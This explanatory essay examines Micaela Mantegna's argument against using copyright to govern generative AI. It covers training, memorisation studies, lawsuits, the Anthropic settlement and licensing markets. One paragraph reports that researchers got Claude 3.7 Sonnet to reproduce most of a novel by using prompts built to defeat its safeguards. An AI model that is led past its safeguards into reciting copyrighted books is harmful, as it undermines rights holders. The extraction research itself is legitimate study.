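# Micaela Mantegna's "ARTificial" and the case against using copyright to govern generative AI

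## What does the essay argue, and where does copyright law stand on AI training?

*ARTificial* is an essay by the Argentine lawyer Micaela Mantegna about whether copyright is a sensible way to govern generative AI, systems that produce new text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from existing examples. The Yale Law Journal Forum, the journal's online companion, published it on 22 April 2024. Developers collect most of their training data from the open web, and much of it is under copyright. By early 2024, artists, authors and newspapers had sued the best-known developers in the United States, and many of the plaintiffs hoped the courts would make the companies ask permission, give credit and pay. Mantegna thinks copyright is unlikely to bring working artists any of this, and that expanding it to try to do so would harm the public.

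Before the essay, Mantegna published a Spanish-language book on the subject, *ARTEficial: Creatividad, Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho de Autor*, in 2022. That year she also tested OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 for faults as an outside "red teamer". She then ran her own experiment, repeatedly asking for the Mona Lisa and adding only "in the style of" and an artist, a style or a situation, to see how inventive the pictures would be when the human contributed almost nothing. She is an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and also works on video game law, the source of several of the essay's examples.

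The essay has four parts. The first three cover the technology, creativity and whether a machine can have it, and the ethics of the industry. In the fourth, Mantegna makes her case against copyright, with five arguments from the artist's side and nine from society's. She calls the essay a work in progress and leaves remedies for later.

Although Mantegna opposes using copyright to govern generative AI, she thinks the labour behind training data should be paid for. In her view, AI developers are appropriating it unethically and threatening the livelihoods of the people who did it. She also cares about consent, credit and artists' reputations. Continental European law protects some of this as "moral rights", though companies there often get round these rights with confidentiality agreements and contracts that bar workers from claiming credit.

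Much of Mantegna's criticism is of language, such as headlines about AI "pirating" art, that conflates what is wrong with what is illegal. She thinks this confusion wins public sympathy but fails in court. Someone infringes copyright only by doing what the law reserves for the copyright owner (copying, adapting, distributing, performing or displaying the work) without permission and when no exception applies. She would therefore ask whether the works an AI produces infringe the rights in the works it was trained on, rather than whether AI "copies" artists.

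The distinction is sound, but her replacement question covers only the system's output, and most of the American lawsuits are mainly about the material used to train it. A developer who downloads a million books has made a million copies, whatever the model later produces.

Mantegna makes four hedged claims about legal doctrine. Training may not make a "copy" in the legal sense. It may be fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed uses. Copyright does not protect style. An AI output is not automatically a derivative work, which is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation or a film version, and normally needs the owner's permission.

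### Diffusion models and the "collage tool"

The argument about copies starts from how image generators work. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, is a diffusion model. During training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a picture and has a neural network estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The program compares the estimate with the actual noise, then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to reduce the error. It repeats this for an enormous number of pictures and at every noise level, from light grain to pure static. A companion model called CLIP turns a phrase and a picture into two lists of numbers, and the angle between them measures how well the phrase fits the picture. To make a new image, the program starts from static and removes a little noise at a time, steering towards whatever fits the user's phrase.

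Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI in January 2023 and called its image generator "a 21st-century collage tool". Mantegna objects that their complaint leaves out the stage at which the model learns how words and pictures correspond, and so implies that each result can be traced to particular training images. She is right about the mechanism. The finished model has no stored pictures to cut from, and its files take up only a few gigabytes, or a byte or two per training image.

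She is less secure on latents, the compressed pictures that Stable Diffusion works on. The complaint described a latent as "just another copy" of a training image. That is close to the truth during training, because a decoder can turn a training picture's latent back into something very like the original, but it is false during generation, when the latent begins as random numbers.

### Whether a trained model is a copy

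American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. Mantegna gives two reasons why training might not involve copying under this definition. She argues that extracting the statistical relation between a caption and an image does not reproduce the image. She also argues that the images may not be fixed, because LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, lists web addresses and contains no images.

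The point about web addresses does little to help a developer, because training on an image requires downloading it, and that download is a copy. LAION itself had to process the pictures to filter its 5.85 billion image-text pairs with CLIP. In September 2024 a Hamburg court found that LAION had downloaded a photographer's picture to check it against its description, and excused the copying only under Germany's exception for scientific research. In the main American cases over books, the developers did not deny copying and defended it as fair use.

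Whether the finished model is also a copy is a harder question. It depends on memorisation, which occurs when a model retains training material closely enough that someone can reproduce it. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested the 350,000 images that recurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, which were the most likely to be reproduced. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption and found only about a hundred near-copies.

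The figures for books are much higher. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) of a book at a time and calculated the probability that the model would reproduce the next 50 exactly. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability exceeded one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. The share was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a suit against Meta.

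*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems from 2025, which have safeguards against such extraction. The researchers supplied the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for the continuation. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the same Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers used prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%.

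These results make it untenable to claim that language models hold no copies. Text that a prompt can extract from the weights fits the statutory phrase about the help of a machine rather well. But the figure for *Sandman Slim* shows that models don't memorise every book they are trained on, so a plaintiff would have to prove memorisation work by work. Mantegna mentions memorisation mainly as a fault that developers such as OpenAI try to prevent. Some of their measures only filter the output, which can stop a model from reciting a book but doesn't remove the book from the weights.

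Courts have split in the same way. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in GEMA v. OpenAI, a case about the lyrics of nine well-known German songs that ChatGPT had returned in response to simple prompts. The court held that lyrics memorised in a model's weights are reproductions, and that the European exception for text and data mining does not cover them because keeping a text goes beyond analysing it. The judgment was open to appeal.

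A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled the other way in Getty Images v. Stability AI. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" imported into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the model does not store or reproduce Getty's works, though she found limited trademark infringement where outputs carried Getty's watermark. Getty obtained permission to appeal on the copyright point. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich judges had seen recited lyrics, while the London judge had no such evidence about the model's weights.

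The American artists' case, Andersen v. Stability AI, has gone further than Mantegna's criticism of it would suggest. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the artists pursue the theory that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of their works. They had pointed to research on memorisation and to a boast by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them. A judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling means only that the artists may try to prove their theory.

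### Style and derivative works

Mantegna's argument is stronger on style. Copyright protects particular expressions, not ideas, and a manner of drawing counts as an idea, so an illustrator has no claim merely because a generator imitates their style. But many requests for a style produce images that contain more than style. Characters have their own protection, and Disney and Universal filled their June 2025 complaint against the image company Midjourney with pictures of recognisable ones.

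Two judges had already reached Mantegna's view on derivative works before the essay appeared. In October 2023, Judge Orrick doubted that every Stable Diffusion image could be derivative of the artists' work when the artists could not point to outputs resembling it. A month later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria called "nonsensical" the idea that a language model is itself an adaptation of the books in its training data. An output infringes if it is substantially similar to a protected work, which a court decides by comparing the two. Mantegna makes nearly the same argument, and adds that even a true collage could still be defended as fair use.

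### Fair use

For most developers, then, the outcome depends on fair use. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, especially whether it is "transformative"; the nature of the work; how much of it was used; and the effect on the market for it. Mantegna relies on Authors Guild v. Google, in which a federal appeals court held in 2015 that Google did not need permission to scan whole library books to make them searchable. She reasons that courts could treat training the same way, because what a model does with a work in training is so unlike the ordinary enjoyment of it.

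Two San Francisco judges ruled on AI training within two days of each other in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training language models on books was highly transformative and a fair use. He told authors who feared a flood of competing books that they might as well complain about schools that teach children to write. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries to keep as a permanent collection, and Alsup held that this was not fair use, whatever the company later did with them. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement before any appeals court could review his reasoning.

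In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Chhabria also found training transformative and ruled for the developer. He thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor, because one person with a model can quickly produce countless competing works. He wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. His theory was market dilution, in which AI-made works crowd out the originals without copying any one of them. Meta won because the thirteen authors had brought no real evidence of it. Mantegna's prediction about transformation held up in both cases, but Chhabria's opinion shows that finding training transformative might not settle whether it is lawful.

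The US Copyright Office had taken a similar view a month earlier, in May 2025, in a "pre-publication" version of the third part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The Office concluded that assembling a training set involves copying, and that a model's weights may themselves infringe if they retain substantial protected expression. It gave no single answer on fair use. It thought non-commercial research that cannot reproduce the works in its outputs would probably qualify, but commercial copying of vast numbers of works to make competing content, especially from pirated sources, probably would not. It accepted market dilution as a form of harm under the fourth fair use factor, and said that imitating a style could contribute to it, even though copyright does not protect style. It wanted the market for training licences to develop without government intervention for the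 time being. The report does not bind courts. The Office released it a day before President Trump's administration dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training found for the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's database. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from judgments that answered it well or badly. To frame the questions, they used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, revised his 2023 ruling and rejected the fair-use defence. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit agreed. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute an ordinary copyright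 case and held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough to protect.

The Third Circuit's reasoning bears directly on Mantegna's analogy, which compares what happens inside the machine with what a reader does. ROSS argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, which served only to train the system. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the judges looked past that step to the purpose of the finished product. Westlaw and ROSS both used headnotes to help lawyers find law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Google Books was different because it served a purpose other than reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas ROSS hoped to replace Westlaw. Because the court compared what the two products are for, a developer gains little under its test from the strangeness of the training process if the model then does the same job as the works it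 learned from.

ROSS also lost on whether it needed to copy, a point that may help other developers. It could have written its questions from some ten million judgments that were free of copyright, and the court would not excuse copying for convenience. OpenAI has told a House of Lords committee, in a passage Mantegna quotes, that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. This is an argument from necessity, which ROSS could not make, though it also sounds like an admission. The argument may have limited force, because the software cases that excused necessary copying concerned access to functional parts of programs that no one could own, whereas OpenAI wants the prose itself.

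The decision is open to dispute. ROSS's system only retrieved passages from existing judgments and generated nothing. In *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Jahner (2026) listed two further differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which are that headnotes are not very creative and that ROSS competed more directly with its source. Authors Alliance objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the headnotes should not have been protected at all under the merger doctrine, which denies copyright in the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. Even so, copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in the generative AI cases almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

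The largest of those cases, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, combines the suits of the Authors Guild, the New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November, by the count in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI on fair use. Masnick (2026), in *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, endorses that position but distrusts the department's motives.

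Two of the briefs show the current disagreement. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, contends that training is profoundly transformative, that nobody could license content at the scale of the internet, and that individual rights are poorly suited to addressing a collective harm such as market dilution. The last point is close to Mantegna's view of copyright. Sag accepts that some indirect substitution might count as harm, and that whether a developer had lawful access to the works may matter.

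The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, replies that a licensing market for training already exists and that developers are damaging it. It also argues that a 2023 Supreme Court ruling undercut the decisions OpenAI relies on. In that case, the Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of the musician Prince based on a photographer's picture, holding that a new work needs further justification if it serves much the same commercial purpose as the original. The ruling is also a difficulty for Mantegna, because the Google Books decision she relies on predates it.

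Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new lawsuits that month. Any appeal from Judge Stein's ruling on fair use would go to the Second Circuit, which decided Authors Guild v. Google.

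## Would copyright get artists asked, credited and paid?

A ruling against OpenAI would help copyright owners, many of whom did not make the works they own. Mantegna begins her case from the artist's side with this gap between authorship and ownership. Copyright normally belongs to the author at first, but authors routinely sign it over to a publisher, record label or studio to get their work released. She expects the benefit of any new right over training data to go to these companies too. She compares this to giving more lunch money to a child whose bullies take it every day, which only enriches the bullies. The analogy comes from the law professor Rebecca Giblin and the novelist Cory Doctorow, whose book *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022) is about the companies that stand between artists and their audiences.

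Mantegna's main example is Taylor Swift, whose first label owned the recordings of her first six albums and sold them in 2019 against her wishes. *ARTificial* makes the example seem more one-sided than it is. Swift had kept her rights as a songwriter, which helped her re-record the albums and keep the old versions out of films and advertisements. She bought the originals back in 2025. Copyright gave her leverage, but few musicians have as many fans willing to buy re-recorded albums.

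Another of Mantegna's examples, the 2023 actors' strike, is doubtful, at least in the United States. She says the actors already held copyright in their performances, so the trouble must have been in their contracts. But in Garcia v. Google (2015), a federal appeals court found that an actress probably had no copyright in her five-second performance, which a producer had dubbed and put into an anti-Islamic film. The judges treated the film as a single work and feared confusion if every performer owned a piece of it. Studio contracts usually make the studio the legal author anyway, though many other countries do give performers separate rights. This does little damage to her wider argument, since the actors had to win their terms by bargaining, but the strike isn't evidence that copyright failed to pay people who had it.

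### Consent and opt-outs

Mantegna doubts that a right to refuse would help someone who needs the job very much. A studio can write permission for AI training into its standard contract, and an illustrator who sees colleagues signing will probably sign too. Her evidence comes from the video game industry, where confidentiality agreements can stop translators from listing a game in their portfolios. Copyright covers translations, but these translators still had to campaign to be named in the credits, under the slogan #TranslatorsInTheCredits.

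She is equally sceptical of opt-outs, under which developers may train on a work unless its owner objects. An objection made after training comes too late, because the work has already altered the model's weights and nobody can simply delete it from them. The developer would have to train a new model without the work, or use experimental "unlearning" methods that only approximate this. Writers may also have more trouble than illustrators noticing that a model has learned from them, since a borrowed style is easier to see in a picture than in prose.

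Events since 2024 mostly support her argument. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that was to let creators exclude their works from training, but the company missed its own 2025 deadline. In the European Union, copyright owners can reserve their rights against commercial text and data mining. But in December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court held that a ban written in ordinary English in a picture agency's website terms was not effective against LAION, because the photographer had not shown that software in 2021 could read it.

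The Copyright Alliance also thinks opt-outs fail. The usual way to opt out is to put a file on a website that tells automated programs to stay away. The file does nothing about copies of the work elsewhere, and creators have to do the work of objecting. Unlike Mantegna, the Alliance concludes that developers should have to get permission first. Such a rule would protect authors who never hear about a training set, which an opt-out cannot do. But it would not improve anyone's bargaining position, and the copyright owner would still be the one to give permission.

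### The cost of suing

Mantegna cites an average cost of $278,000 to take a copyright case through appeal, nearly sixteen times the average of $17,500 a year that full-time authors then earned from writing. The figures come from a 2017 Copyright Alliance post about a proposed small-claims court for creators. Congress has since created one, the Copyright Claims Board, which opened in 2022 and can award up to $30,000. But defendants can opt out, so it is of little use against an AI company that would rather fight in federal court.

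Mantegna also foresees a "litigation treadmill". Artists would have to identify their work in each model and sue each developer, while new models appeared faster than the courts could rule. Developers might redesign their systems to get around a judgment, forcing artists to start again. Class actions spread the cost, but Mantegna points out that class members have little say in strategy, generally lose the right to sue separately, and may never collect the money they are owed.

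### The Anthropic settlement

The settlement of Bartz v. Anthropic, in which the maker of Claude agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its pirated books, tests several of these predictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, sets out the terms. They cover 482,460 books, and by April somebody had claimed a share for 91.3% of them. The typical claim rate in a class action is around 10%, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

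The class action also removed most of the problem of cost, because the lawyers took their pay from the settlement fund. They estimated their work at about 34,000 hours, worth $27 million at their hourly rates. They first asked for $300 million, then for $187.5 million, and the judge awarded about $101.5 million, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that $3,127 would remain for each claimed book after fees and expenses, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) on Writer Beware, a blog for authors.

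The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, scheduled the first round of payments for the week of 23 November 2026, for books whose claimants agree on their shares. The Authors Guild puts the first instalment at $2,203.56 a book, about 70% of the total. The balance will follow Anthropic's last payment into the fund, which is due within 30 days of its stock market flotation in November. Two law firms have appealed against their exclusion from the attorneys' fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

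The authors waited just over two years from lawsuit to first payment, which is quick for copyright litigation. Google v. Oracle, the case Mantegna uses for comparison, took more than a decade. But the authors had unusual leverage. American law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, without proof of any loss, so Anthropic faced a theoretical bill of $72 billion. That liability came from the piracy. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can avoid it by buying a printed book and scanning it. The author then gets the royalty on one copy, or nothing if the copy is second-hand. Mantegna expected this kind of workaround.

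The settlement also left out most of what Anthropic had downloaded. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and had been registered with the US Copyright Office, broadly within five years of publication and before the download. The 482,460 eligible works come to less than 7% of Anthropic's seven million pirated copies, though duplicates explain part of the gap. Some authors missed out because their publishers had neglected to register their books. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for the loss.

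For the books that did qualify, the settlement paid only people who owned the rights or were entitled to continuing income such as royalties. Translators who had worked for a flat fee therefore received nothing, as the Authors Guild explains. For most books still under contract, the default was to split the money equally between author and publisher, which left a sole author about $1,560. Authors who had published their own books, or had got their rights back, could claim the whole sum. Textbooks had no default split, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that some authors said the educational publishers Wiley and Pearson were claiming between 75% and 90%.

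Half is far more than the bullies leave in the analogy, and more than the share of sales most authors earn in royalties. But the split still favors publishers with many titles. Writer Beware estimated that Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, would receive about $21 million before fees as its half. In September 2026, many authors also discovered that publishers had claimed all the money for books in print, or a share of the money for books whose rights had returned to the author. One author found such claims on 16 books. Several publishers blamed errors in bulk claims and corrected them, but in November Writer Beware was still hearing of corrections that had failed.

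The settlement did almost nothing for consent or credit. Some authors asked for a licensing scheme, for Claude to name its sources, or for models to be deleted. The judge replied that these requests went beyond the settlement and its available remedies. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic was paying for having trained Claude on pirated books, but Anthropic maintains that it did not train any of its commercially released models on the two pirate collections in the case. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but it does not have to ask authors before training on lawfully bought copies.

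Under the settlement, authors gave up only claims about past copying. They kept claims about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, which is good for them, but they would have to sue again to pursue those claims. Owners of 1,802 works opted out in time, and about 100 authors and publishers who rejected the settlement have since brought their own cases.

### Licensing deals

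Licences are a better test of consent, because the developer pays for future use and somebody has to agree to it. Most contracts are secret, but a few publishers have disclosed how they treat the writers whose work they license.

In November 2024 HarperCollins asked some of its non-fiction authors whether it could license their books for AI training to a technology company, reportedly Microsoft, for three years. The fee was $5,000 a title, half of it for the author, and a book was included only if its author agreed. The writer Daniel Kibblesmith published his offer and turned it down. The Authors Guild welcomed giving authors the choice but thought half was far too much for the publisher, because the Guild believes the right to license AI training belongs to authors unless they have expressly given it away.

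By contrast, Wiley, which publishes textbooks and academic research, confirmed that authors could not opt out of two AI deals from which it expected $44 million in 2024. Authors would receive whatever royalties their existing contracts provided. Copyright was equally strong in both cases, but the contracts and the publishers' willingness to ask differed, which is Mantegna's point about consent.

The French newspaper Le Monde is a harder case for Mantegna. It has agreed to give its journalists 25% of the revenue from its AI deals, including one with OpenAI. The share follows an agreement over the "neighbouring right", a right closely related to copyright that a 2019 EU directive gave press publishers. The directive also requires publishers to pass an appropriate share of the money on to authors. So a new right can benefit workers as well as intermediaries if the law creating it also addresses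 the workers' share.

### Dividing credit among billions of works

None of these payments depends on how much a particular work contributed to a particular output. Mantegna thinks copyright could not pay or credit artists on that basis even if they won in court. LAION-5B contains 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions, and she notes that about six billion people were alive in 1999. If every picture supported a claim on every output, it would be like giving each of those people a copyright interest in every image Stable Diffusion makes.

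Her number is too high for Stable Diffusion, whose developers used only parts of LAION-5B. An article she cites, by the writer Andy Baio, puts the number at 2.3 billion images. The correction makes little difference to what artists would earn. If a developer shared $1 billion equally, each pair would bring in about 17 cents under her figure and 43 cents under Baio's. An illustrator with 1,000 pictures in the collection would get about $170 or $430.

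But this calculation counts against any equal payment per work, whether or not it is based on copyright. A public fund that divided the same $1 billion equally would also pay 43 cents a picture. The Anthropic settlement reached $3,000 a book because it excluded so many. Spread over all seven million downloads, the $1.5 billion would have come to about $214 each before fees. Any scheme on this scale has to leave out most works or pay some more than others to make a difference to anyone's income.

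Paying artists more when their work has more influence on an output requires measuring that influence. Mantegna calls this nearly impossible at scale, which now looks too pessimistic for images. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024), Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues made a model unlearn a picture it had generated, then looked for the training pictures on which its performance had worsened most. They took these to be the main influences. To check, they trained new models without those training pictures and found that the new models were worse at producing the generated picture. This retraining was feasible because the full training set had only about 118,000 images.

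The same group's *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) trained a search system to imitate the slow method and picked out influential pictures for Stable Diffusion in a few seconds. But nobody can repeatedly retrain a model of that size to confirm the results. The method also needs access to the training data, which most developers keep secret, and it produces a ranking that someone would still have to convert into payments.

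Jiachen Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do that in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns together. If copyright owners added their works to the training set one after another, each addition would make a given output more or less likely. An owner's share depends on the average change their works make, taken over every order in which the owners could join. Two owners whose works have the same effect get the same share. But an exact calculation needs a model for every possible combination of owners, which means 16 for four owners and more than a billion for thirty. The experiments used small image collections with few owners, and anything larger would rely on approximations that the owners could dispute.

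A stricter idea would tie payment to the works an output needed. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) propose that an output should count as infringing a work if the model could not have generated the output without it, whether or not the two look alike. They treat each work as a point in space, and a generator as a rule that turns a set of points into everything a model could make from them, such as every possible blend. If removing a point makes some blends impossible, those blends would infringe the removed work.

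Liang and Lu then prove that if very unusual works are exponentially rare, the proportion of outputs that infringe falls towards zero as the collection grows, because other works can nearly always stand in for any single one. If unusual works are more common, some outputs may still depend on a single work however large the collection becomes. Their analysis is theoretical and does not trace real outputs, but it suggests that even perfect tracing could leave most artists unpaid. An illustrator in a crowded style would have no claim under this test, because the AI model could have produced the output without that illustrator's work, even if it could not have done so without any work in that style.

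## Would wider copyright entrench large companies and harm the public?

Mantegna thinks wider copyright would give the largest AI developers a moat, a cost or legal barrier that protects them from new competitors. If it instead made AI companies compete more fairly, the public might benefit even if individual artists gained little.

Training a leading model is already expensive. Copyright adds to the expense because developers must either pay for licences or risk heavy damages. Business customers also fear being sued, so large developers promise to cover them. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to pay if customers were sued over the output of its Copilot assistants, and OpenAI made a similar promise two months later. A start-up can offer the same terms, but its promise is worth little if one lawsuit could bankrupt the company.

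Mantegna adds that companies may use copyright to keep rivals away from finished models. In 2023 Meta had GitHub take down a program for downloading leaked copies of its Llama model, and later that year it argued in court that it could train on authors' books without permission. This part of her argument is weaker because a computer sets a model's weights automatically, so a court might decide that they have no author and no copyright. Developers rely more on contracts. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output to build competing models, and in January 2025 the company said it had some evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had done so.

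The best evidence that wider copyright would entrench large companies is the case of ROSS Intelligence, a legal search start-up that lost to Thomson Reuters in the Third Circuit. ROSS had asked to license Westlaw's material, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. That December, ROSS announced that it was closing because the lawsuit prevented it from raising money. Judge Montgomery-Reeves described ROSS as "a new competitor" when it had been out of business for more than five years. Anthropic, by contrast, announced $13 billion of new investment in the same month that it agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement.

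### Licence prices and who can pay them

Licences are cheap for the biggest developers. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, 100 times the annual value of that deal. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released that December, at $5.6 million in rented chips. A $50 million licence would have cost nearly nine times as much. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's figure omits earlier research, and the News Corp deal also lets ChatGPT display articles. A small developer could also license less.

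How much a developer pays for training books depends heavily on whether the law requires a licence or only a purchased copy. Books3, a pirated collection that Meta and others used for training, contains almost 200,000 titles. At the $5,000 a title that HarperCollins offered, a three-year licence for that many books would cost nearly $1 billion. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, a developer could instead buy a copy of each book and scan it, which at $10 a copy would cost about $2 million plus the scanning. A start-up might be able to afford $2 million but not $1 billion.

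Most of the known buyers are large. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes a tracker kept by Rob Kelly, who finds that training is becoming a smaller part of the deals. Publishers are increasingly paid when an AI product uses their articles in its answers. According to Pachal's *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (2026), OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and others seem to be signing fewer big agreements. Google recently added CNN and the British newspaper group Reach as partners, according to Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026). Smaller developers also sign deals, as the French company Mistral did in January 2025 when it licensed Agence France-Presse's news stories. But we can't tell from a list of deals how many developers wanted a licence and couldn't afford one.

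The market for AI licences favours buyers, although the Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) calls it "robust and expanding". Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, reports that buyers set the terms and that brokers have built an estimated $1 billion business reselling scraped content, with very little of the money reaching newsrooms. Low prices would make it easier for smaller AI companies to compete with large ones, but they would also defeat much of the purpose of requiring licences.

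Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, warn that exclusive deals lock material away from everyone else, even those who could pay for it. They also distinguish existing data, much of which the leading developers have already used, from new material, which is moving behind paywalls and into private contracts. Late restrictions can favour developers that already have the data. For example, Meta had already trained on Books3 when its host removed it in August 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group.

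Start-ups and open projects have had mixed results. Universal Music, the largest record company, sued the music generator Udio and settled in October 2025. Udio survived, but on terms shaped by Universal. It stopped letting users download their songs and began work on a licensed service that would keep the music on its own platform. The non-profit research group EleutherAI avoided the need for such a deal by collecting eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under open licences. In June 2025 it reported that small models trained on this text performed about as well as Meta's Llama models of the same size from 2023. So developers can train useful models without paying for licences, though EleutherAI's models were about two years behind.

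Defenders of licensing can reply that free training also favours large companies. If everybody may use the same data free, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, the best engineers and the most private data. Google would still own YouTube, and a start-up would still have to rent computing power. They would be right that copyright did not create the concentration in AI and that weakening it would not end it, but this doesn't show that licence fees are harmless. A start-up may find a way to train with fewer chips, as DeepSeek did, but engineering cannot help if an owner refuses to license at any price. The moat argument is therefore strongest where the copyright owner is also a competitor, as Thomson Reuters was.

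### Copyright poisoning

Mantegna also worries that wider copyright could harm companies that use AI tools. If a studio puts one AI-generated character or cloned voice into a video game, and nobody knows whether the tool was trained lawfully, doubt about that element may spread to the whole game and stop its release. She calls this "copyright poisoning". As AI-made material becomes more common and harder to trace, she expects insurance costs to rise and artists to face demands to prove that they worked without AI, which may be impossible. She calls the result "ouroboros copyright", after the serpent that eats its own tail, because copyright becomes so wide that the risk of litigation damages the creative industries it was meant to support.

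The example combines two different legal risks. One is that the studio may not own the character, because American law gives no copyright to purely AI-generated material. A rival could then copy the character, but not the rest of the game. In 2023 the US Copyright Office drew the same line for the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, cancelling protection for its Midjourney images but keeping it for the text and the arrangement.

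The other risk is that the character infringes somebody else's copyright. That could delay a release, though judges may prefer to award money rather than block it. In 2011 a tattoo artist sued Warner Bros. over *The Hangover Part II*, in which a character wakes up with a copy of the tattoo on Mike Tyson's face. The judge thought the artist would probably win but refused to block the film. Other claims fail early. According to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, a New York judge dismissed, for now, a freelance artist's claim that Hachette had used AI to make book covers derived from his art, because he had not shown substantial similarity.

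Developers have continued to release games made with generative AI. Mantegna cites reports from 2023 that Valve, which runs the dominant PC games store, Steam, was rejecting games with AI-made art. Valve changed its policy in January 2024, three months before her essay appeared, and now accepts most such games if the developer discloses the use of AI. By mid-2025 developers had disclosed AI use in nearly 8,000 Steam games, about 7% of the store. Some of the remaining caution about AI has little to do with copyright. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its makers had used generative AI during development. The awards' rules forbade this regardless of how courts ruled on AI training.

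### Wide copyright or unsettled law?

Poisoning comes from legal uncertainty, so a clear rule in either direction would relieve much of it. If courts held training to be lawful, a studio would only need to check that its character didn't resemble someone else's. If they required licences, it could choose a licensed tool. Adobe already sells one called Firefly, an image generator trained mainly on Adobe's own stock library, and offers to cover business customers' legal costs. Cooper and colleagues argue that uncertainty also raises barriers to entry and favours companies with large legal teams. ROSS, for example, closed because of the lawsuit against it, years before any judge had decided whether it had infringed.

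But a clear duty to obtain licences would not by itself enable new companies to enter the market. Thomson Reuters could still have refused ROSS a licence, and Adobe is a large company. The rule would also have to guarantee every developer access on affordable terms.

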